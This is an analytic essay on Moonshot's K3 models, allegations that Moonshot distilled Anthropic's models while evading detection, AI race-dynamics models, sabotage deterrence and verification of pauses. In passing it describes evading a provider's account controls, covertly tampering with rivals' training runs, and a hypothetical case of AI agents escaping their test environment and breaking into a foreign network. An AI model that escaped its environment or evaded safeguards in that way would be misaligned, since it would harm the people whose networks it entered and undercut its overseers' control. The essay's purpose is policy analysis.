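By the time the test appeared, the debate had shifted to how Moonshot had built K3. American officials said the company had distilled American models. To distill a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and tasks, usually discards the poor answers, and trains another model to produce the good ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) calls the two models teacher and student. American companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid rivals from doing so.

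In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. According to Taboga, Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges and attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. Moonshot's exchanges concentrated on coding, using software tools and agent tasks, which are also K3's strongest areas. The Chinese government called such accusations "groundless".

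A rough calculation shows what 3.4 million exchanges could and could not do. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would amount to

3.4 million × 2,000 = 6.8 billion tokens,

which is less than 0.05% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Even exchanges ten times as long would not come close to replacing pre-training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. But post-training uses far less data, and good examples can matter a great deal there. McGuire also says that distillation replaces only part of the work of training a model.

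Taboga gives a reason to think that a distilled model will be weak at long tasks. The student learns what the teacher did in situations the teacher reached. Once the student makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that the examples don't cover, and it hasn't learned how to recover. If it has a probability ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, the chance that it departs at least once in T steps is

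1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 100-step task. Training by trial and reward, which DeepSeek used for R1, avoids this problem because the model learns to correct its own errors. American companies also hide or summarise their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

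Moonshot reported that K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. If that is accurate, copying alone probably doesn't explain K3's performance. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Claude's answers first and then had it practise.

### The White House allegations

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Quartz (2026) also quotes his claim that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale. He said the company switched between ways of accessing the models to avoid detection.

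Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3's training had included Fable's answers. He may have had secret evidence or information from Anthropic, which can see who uses its models. Outsiders could only judge the claim from K3 itself.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a joking reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from scratch using Fable's answers, but Kratsios had not made that claim. Post-training can be quick, and for DeepSeek-V3 it took under 0.2% of the chip-hours. The dates are also open to dispute, since scaling01 counts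 37 days between the two launches. According to Taboga, Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied using Fable's answers for K3.

McGuire also pointed out that K3 often introduces itself as Claude and that its style resembles Fable's. Both fit the allegation, but a model could also pick up the name and some of the style from the large amount of Claude's writing now on the web. The resemblance to Fable is the better clue, because Fable's writing had had little time to spread.

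The Decoder suggested that K3's hacking test result also supported the allegation. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so a company that collected Claude's answers would get plenty of good programming and very little hacking. A model trained on those answers would then be strong at programming and weak at hacking, as K3 was. This is plausible, but K3 was also weak at FrontierMath, and Anthropic has no similar reason to block mathematics. A company that put most of its effort into coding and office work could have produced the same pattern without copying anyone.

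Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. Moonshot had not disclosed what hardware it used for K3. Its launch post describes K3 writing software for Nvidia's older H200 and for another company's chip, but that was a test of the finished model and does not show which chips Moonshot trained it on.

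Other people stated the allegation with more certainty when they repeated it. The headline of the article that quotes Kratsios left out "likely". Nine days later, McGuire said the White House had stated that Moonshot reached K3's level by training it on banned chips in Thailand. Heuer had suspected that readers of intelligence reports similarly ignore caveats.

### How Moonshot got the capability, and whether it had it

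Several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and argued that nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called the alleged distillation "a heist". They disagreed about whether distillation is theft, and the answer doesn't affect how good K3 was.

Observers would have been wrong to lower their estimates of K3's present ability because of the cheating allegations against Moonshot, even if every one was true. K3 could still do what it did in the tests, and after 27 July anyone with enough chips could run it. Similarly, the Soviet bomb worked even though spies had saved the project a year or two.

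The allegations matter much more for forecasts. A company that depends on copying a leader's answers will find it hard to overtake that leader, and may fall behind if the leader cuts off access. If Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s, the model is also poor evidence that Chinese developers can manage with Huawei's chips. McGuire concluded that China was becoming more dependent on American technology and wanted the U.S. government to cut off Chinese companies' access to American computing power. According to Thairath Online, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding the company to its trade blacklist if it confirmed the violations.

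Officials also wanted to leave room for ordinary distillation. Axios reports that the White House treated distillation as theft when it was done on an industrial scale and involved fake accounts, evasion or broken terms of service. American companies copy Chinese models too, though perhaps on different terms. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged basing one of its main products on an earlier Kimi model, whose weights Moonshot had published.

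### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

K3's position near the top did not last long. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators suspected that American companies hold back finished models to answer rivals' releases. Taboga found no public evidence of this, but the timing shows how much a claim of parity can depend on when it is made. Moonshot could build K3 but did not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted it, so it stopped accepting new subscribers for a time.

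Meanwhile, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap in hacking more thoroughly. It estimated that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Clark, on 70 narrow tasks GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models seem to be worse at combining skills over a long attack than at using each skill separately. Taboga's argument about copying would predict roughly this, but there could be other reasons.

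UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same 70 tasks once its weights were public, but does not appear to have published the results by early December. When the joint assessment was updated on 12 August, the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was still based on ExploitBench.

On 23 October Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported an independent score of 55 from Artificial Analysis, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. He noted that no open-weight model had ever done so well against the frontier. Moonshot posted the weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*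 page in early November.

K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index in July, two points more than its improved successor, K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had probably changed the tests, so scores from different months are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists ten tests behind the new score, and at least half of them involve coding, office work or automation. K3 was already strongest in these subjects, so K3.1 Pro may be further behind in others.

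*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also mentions allegations of a scandal over paid influencers. Paid praise would be a reason to distrust some of the online enthusiasm, but it would not affect the independent scores.

Hacking tests will be less useful for judging this model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A low score on ExploitBench could therefore reflect Moonshot's caution, and would be little evidence of the model's skill in other fields. Using the July test to measure Chinese AI in general would now be even more misleading.

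The gap in late 2026 was thus very small in coding and office work, at least among released models, and less certain elsewhere. A July forecast offers a way to check progress on a broader measure, Epoch AI's index. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on the index around 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos, with a 90% range from early November to late February.

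## How misjudgement affects an AI race, and proposed remedies

Better tests in July 2026 would have settled much of the argument about K3, but they might not have made the competition safer. A government can relax if it learns that its rival is far behind, but it may hurry and take fewer precautions if it learns that the rival is close. Several researchers have modelled this problem mathematically, and in one early model the race is safest when no competitor knows who is ahead.

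### Why knowing more can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to that team's safety level. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

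A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the two teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, both choose full safety when neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, losing 5 points, so it would gain nothing.

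If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams take the most risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. For instance, if the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the weaker team drops all precautions and scores 1.3, so the stronger team can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without falling behind.

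| Capabilities | Risk of disaster if each team knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Full information reduces the risk when the gap is wide but increases it a lot when the gap is narrow. In this example, the increase outweighs the reduction on average. If enmity falls to 0.5, the average risk falls to 23% with full information and 19% without it. If the maximum capability also falls to 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, full information becomes safer, with a risk of 67% against 78%. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could probably do more to reduce enmity than to control what rivals know.

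Teams in this model may lack information about capabilities, but they never hold false beliefs about them. The example can easily be extended to a team that does. Overestimating a rival can make the stronger team take needless risks. Suppose the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, but the stronger team thinks its rival is at 1.6. It chooses a safety level of 0.2 and creates an 80% risk of disaster in a race it could have won with no risk. Underestimating a rival can let a more reckless team win. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, but the stronger team thinks its rival is at 0.5. It takes full precautions, scores 0.5 and loses to a rival that took none, so disaster is certain.

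### How decisive the race is

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. With two states, the one with the higher score wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between their scores, and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

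Whether openness makes the race safer depends on m, which reflects how much small leads, rather than luck, decide the race. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, openness was more dangerous than secrecy when m was above about 6, and safer when it was lower. When m is high, two states that discover they are level both have a strong reason to cut corners, because a small lead can decide the race. When m is low, cutting corners gains them little, and openness mainly stops weak states from taking risks in a race they are unlikely to win.

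Emery-Xu and colleagues test their reasoning against the missile gap, which they treat as a race in which one side was far ahead and capabilities were secret. The United States wrongly believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. The history only partly supports them, because Kennedy's government kept building after it knew the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose the race for the bomb. A government may have other reasons to continue its programme by the time it corrects its estimate of a rival.

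Some experimental evidence suggests that believing one is behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's last move. A government that overestimates its rival may feel the same pressure, though a game is only a rough guide to how governments behave. A weak competitor may have good reason to wait, however. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

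### Which assumptions fit AI

The models assume a disaster that harms everyone equally. This fairly describes losing control of a very powerful AI system, but not a criminal using a downloaded AI model to rob a bank. They also assume that precautions slow developers down, which is often true, since a company that spends longer testing an AI model usually releases it later.

AI may not be a race with one winner. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, and K3 was ahead of American models on some rankings until Anthropic released a better one a few days later. If leads keep changing hands like this, the race is not very decisive, and openness should help. But a small lead could start to grow if AI systems did most of the research on their successors. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this kind of self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

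Nobody knows how decisive the race is, and rivals may disagree. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners just because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger, so hype could do harm even if everyone knew who was ahead.

Another weakness is that both models treat information as given, whereas companies decide what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses Mythos to introduce a model of this choice. In the model, a laboratory finds proof that its own system is dangerous. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival also learns that the laboratory is probably advanced, and may speed up in response.

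Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the reporting laboratory is advanced. If every laboratory reported its finding, the rival would speed up after every warning. But advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so more of them stay silent, and each published warning becomes weaker evidence of progress. When the rewards for reporting are modest, this continues until the rival puts the chance at exactly 40% and speeds up after only some warnings.

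In this model, paying laboratories to report their findings produces more warnings, but also more racing after each warning. Also giving them a confidential channel reduces the racing per public warning. Ding says public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

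### Threatening a rival's project

Under some policies, a state's estimate of a rival's AI progress could decide whether it attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers already deter each other from seeking permanent dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly tampering with its training, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since each state knows this, it should hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

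Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. The attack therefore depends on what the rival believes, which may be wrong. Suppose a government thinks it would be nine times as bad to let a dangerous project succeed as to attack a harmless one. By the formula for weighing false alarms against misses, it should attack once the probability of danger exceeds

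1 / (1 + 9) = 10%.

If a state attacked every project that it correctly gave just above a 10% chance of being dangerous, about nine in ten of its targets would be harmless. Exaggeration would also become much more dangerous for those who exaggerate. Khrushchev's bluff encouraged the United States to build more missiles, but a similar bluff about superintelligence could provoke an attack on the project.

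*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this kind of deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. Present estimates are far from providing that visibility. Testers' assessments of V4, a model that anyone could download, differed by several months, and Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it. Sabotage could make the estimates worse. Hendrycks and colleagues think tampering could be hidden because training runs are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, but that unpredictability might also prevent a saboteur from knowing whether the tampering had worked.

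They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spying alone and don't attack data centres that only serve ordinary customers. They suggest that in future an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers become good at resisting hacking and covert sabotage, the threat would depend on missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

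### Slowing down without losing the lead

The debate about pacing AI development in the autumn of 2026 also depended on an estimate of rivals' capabilities. In September, Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and argued that the United States could join a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include "speed limits" on AI building better AI. Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

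In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A 90-day wait would set a company back by at most about three months, and probably less, because its researchers could keep working with older models. Estimates of K3's lag ranged from weeks to eight months. Two such waits would leave at least two months of an eight-month American lead, but a single wait could erase a six-week lead.

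In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Bauschard (2026) asked Amodei which capabilities the United States should lead on, by how much and for how long. There is no single answer, since K3 was much closer to US models in coding than in hacking or mathematics. The most relevant capability for a limit on AI-led research is probably skill at AI research, which CAISI's evaluation of V4 did not test directly.

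A bigger lead would make slowing down easier. Anthropic has separately urged the government to protect the lead by tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. The two positions are consistent, though Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

Even an accurate estimate of the lead would not show how long the leader could safely wait, because that also depends on how the follower makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does some research of its own and also picks up ideas from the leader, which close about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows, so in Gan's example a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

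These inputs come from a scenario rather than measurements, so the number of months means little by itself. But the difference between 12 and 4.4 months shows why the arguments about Huawei's chips and Moonshot's alleged distillation matter for pacing. If Moonshot depends on learning from Claude, a slowdown at Anthropic would slow Moonshot too. If Moonshot can do most of the work itself, the United States has less time than the gap in test scores suggests.

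A slowdown in one country could also backfire. In Gan's example, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole, because the follower keeps racing and can catch up just when the systems are most capable and most dangerous.

### Tests, analysts and regular comparisons

Of the proposed remedies, independent testing has been put into practice the most. Government tests by CAISI and UK AISI can correct overestimates based on a developer's choice of benchmarks, and underestimates by people who refuse to believe the developer. The main objection is that CAISI belongs to the department that enforces export controls. Working with another country's testers, as CAISI did for K3, partly answers this objection. Joint testing does not help with a rival's secret models, or when a developer deliberately weakens a skill before release,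 as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

Testing also starts too late to give much warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend continuous monitoring of scientific papers, patents and foreign business activity, and think the hard part is deciding which developments matter. A government could give this job to a permanent technology intelligence centre, where scientists and intelligence analysts work together. Such a centre might have prevented the CIA's mistake over the first Soviet bomb, which its analysts were still forecasting three weeks after the test.

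A single centre could spread one mistaken assumption through the whole government. In 1960 the Army could object to the missile estimates because it had its own analysts. Betts's doubts about reorganisation also apply, since a new office faces the same ambiguous evidence as the old ones.

A net assessment compares both sides on the same measures, including their weaknesses, instead of describing the rival alone. It is a good remedy for the error behind the H200 decision, when officials compared single systems and overlooked total supply. An annual assessment would also give officials a recent comparison to consult when a new model causes alarm. Congress took a step towards this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI to study rivals' progress, among other things.

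But someone has to decide how much weight to give chips, models, engineers and electricity, and that decision can change who appears to be ahead. Chipmakers, laboratories and the Commerce Department would also put pressure on an official comparison, as the armed services did on the missile estimates.

### Arguing the opposite case

Since 2004, American law has required the director of national intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis, a form of organised dissent, where appropriate. Congress created both the post and the requirement in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which it passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Langan Riekhof and Lin would go further and give policymakers a permanent devil's advocate, who would press them to prepare for events they consider unlikely, not just to read a dissenting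 paper about them.

Appointing a devil's advocate is meant to counter the habit of fitting new evidence to an old assumption, as the analysts did with the calcium from Bitterfeld. But if the advocate objects whatever the evidence, the objection is equally likely whether the official view is right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, the objection alone should then not change anyone's estimate. Only the advocate's reasons can do that, and busy officials may not read them. Israel's intelligence services have long had a unit for this purpose, yet the Hamas attack of October 2023 still surprised the country.

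A more practical approach is to form a red team of scientists and engineers, give them the rival's constraints, and ask what they would do in its position. Langan Riekhof and Lin think observers failed to imagine that Chinese engineers would respond to worse chips by tailoring their software closely to the hardware. The technique was decades old but had gone out of fashion while computing power kept getting cheaper. An American team that had to train a good model on H800s might have rediscovered it before R1 came out.

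Red teams fail when their members assume the rival would use the same methods they would. British engineers in 1943 could have spent months playing the German side and still designed a rocket that burned cordite, a solid fuel. Lubbock's news of American work on liquid fuels changed their minds. A red team probably needs people who have used unfamiliar methods, and it should build things where it can instead of only discussing them.

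### Keeping score

Vague forecasts let analysts avoid learning from their mistakes. In 1949, the CIA's director could defend the agency's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb because his analysts had given an earliest date without saying how likely it was. American intelligence agencies have since assigned numerical ranges to the words they use for probability. A 2015 directive, for example, defined "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%.

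Once forecasters give probabilities, others can score them. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores

(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04,

and one who gives it 40% scores 0.36. Over many forecasts, the average shows who is overconfident and who is usually worth listening to. That would have been a fairer test of the Navy's missile estimates in 1960 than its intelligence chief's one memorable error about the atomic bomb.

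The score treats every question as equally important, however. The Foreign Office researcher who reportedly missed only the two world wars in 47 years of forecasts would have an average of about

2 / 47 = 0.04.

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and so would look like an excellent forecaster. A government would have to score rare and dangerous events separately, and might wait decades for enough of them to occur.

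Forecasts about AI are relatively quick to check because new models and test results appear every few weeks. People can score the July forecast of when Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, but they can score a claim like "China has caught up" only if the forecaster names a test and a date.

### Closer ties with laboratories

Langan Riekhof and Lin blame officials' surprise at R1 on too little contact with researchers in universities and companies, who had a more accurate picture of Chinese progress. Regular meetings would cost little and would help when officials underestimate a rival because they don't know about existing evidence. For example, officials could have heard about V2 eight months before R1.

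Officials might hear mainly from people with something to sell, as they did from Nvidia about Huawei. Company insiders can also be wrong about rivals, as OpenAI was about DeepSeek. Officials should also talk to academic researchers, who have interests too but usually gain less from a particular estimate of a Chinese company.

More contact would not help with leaders who hear a warning and do nothing. Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviews after a surprise to ask why policymakers had no plan, as well as why analysts gave no warning. They think the usual focus on failures of warning lets policymakers escape blame for their inaction. Such reviews could make leaders prepare more carefully, but they could also teach leaders to respond to every warning, which would produce more false alarms.

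### Channels between Washington and Beijing

Under the remedies discussed so far, each government still has to estimate its rival's capabilities from outside. Direct talks might help, and in 2026 the United States and China began to arrange them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

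In July 2026, the Washington Examiner relayed a report that the United States and China would begin talks on AI in September, shortly before Xi's visit to the United States on the 24th (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The talks would be the first on AI under the Trump administration. Amodei later praised the White House for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

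A hotline could help prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is a particularly dangerous error. If an American company's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing responded. But a government that had ordered an attack could also use the hotline to claim it was an accident. The two countries would also learn little from incident reports about how good each other's best models are.

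Each side can also misread why the other wants to talk. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. They may have been writing mainly to please readers at home, but if Chinese officials believed this explanation, they would have had less reason to compromise and would probably have been overestimating their own position.

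### Verifying restraint

An agreement to slow down would need more than a hotline. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said it was very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and models two developers who would each like to stop if the other did.

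In their model, the outcome depends on how quickly a developer can tell that its rival has stopped, not on how capable the rival is. If both can tell immediately, both stop by a definite point. If the news takes too long to arrive, they may race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring does not always help, because a developer that can see its rival clearly may prefer to let the rival stop first. When trust is moderate, an improvement in monitoring can therefore ruin a working agreement, and only a much larger improvement restores it. If trust is low enough, both always keep racing.

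Verification may also become harder the longer a pause lasts. Gan points out that both countries may keep adding chips even if nobody trains new models, so a country that secretly restarted could advance faster than before. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but less than six after two years, which leaves the other side less time to detect cheating and respond. The agreement in the example stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause in its Plan A.

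The methods for checking such an agreement are still immature. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists unsolved technical problems in proving to another country that an AI system has particular properties. Amodei's September plan relies on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with the same access as an employee. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. China and the United States would be unlikely to give each other's evaluators that much access, because anyone who could confirm that a laboratory had slowed down could also learn how its models worked.

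As a smaller first step, IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that the United States use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to start preparing verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical means of verification. If the institutes ran the same tests on each other's models, they would probably agree more closely about the gap. But if the tests showed that the two countries were nearly level, Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that both would have a reason to speed up, so it would be safer to agree on limits before sharing the results.
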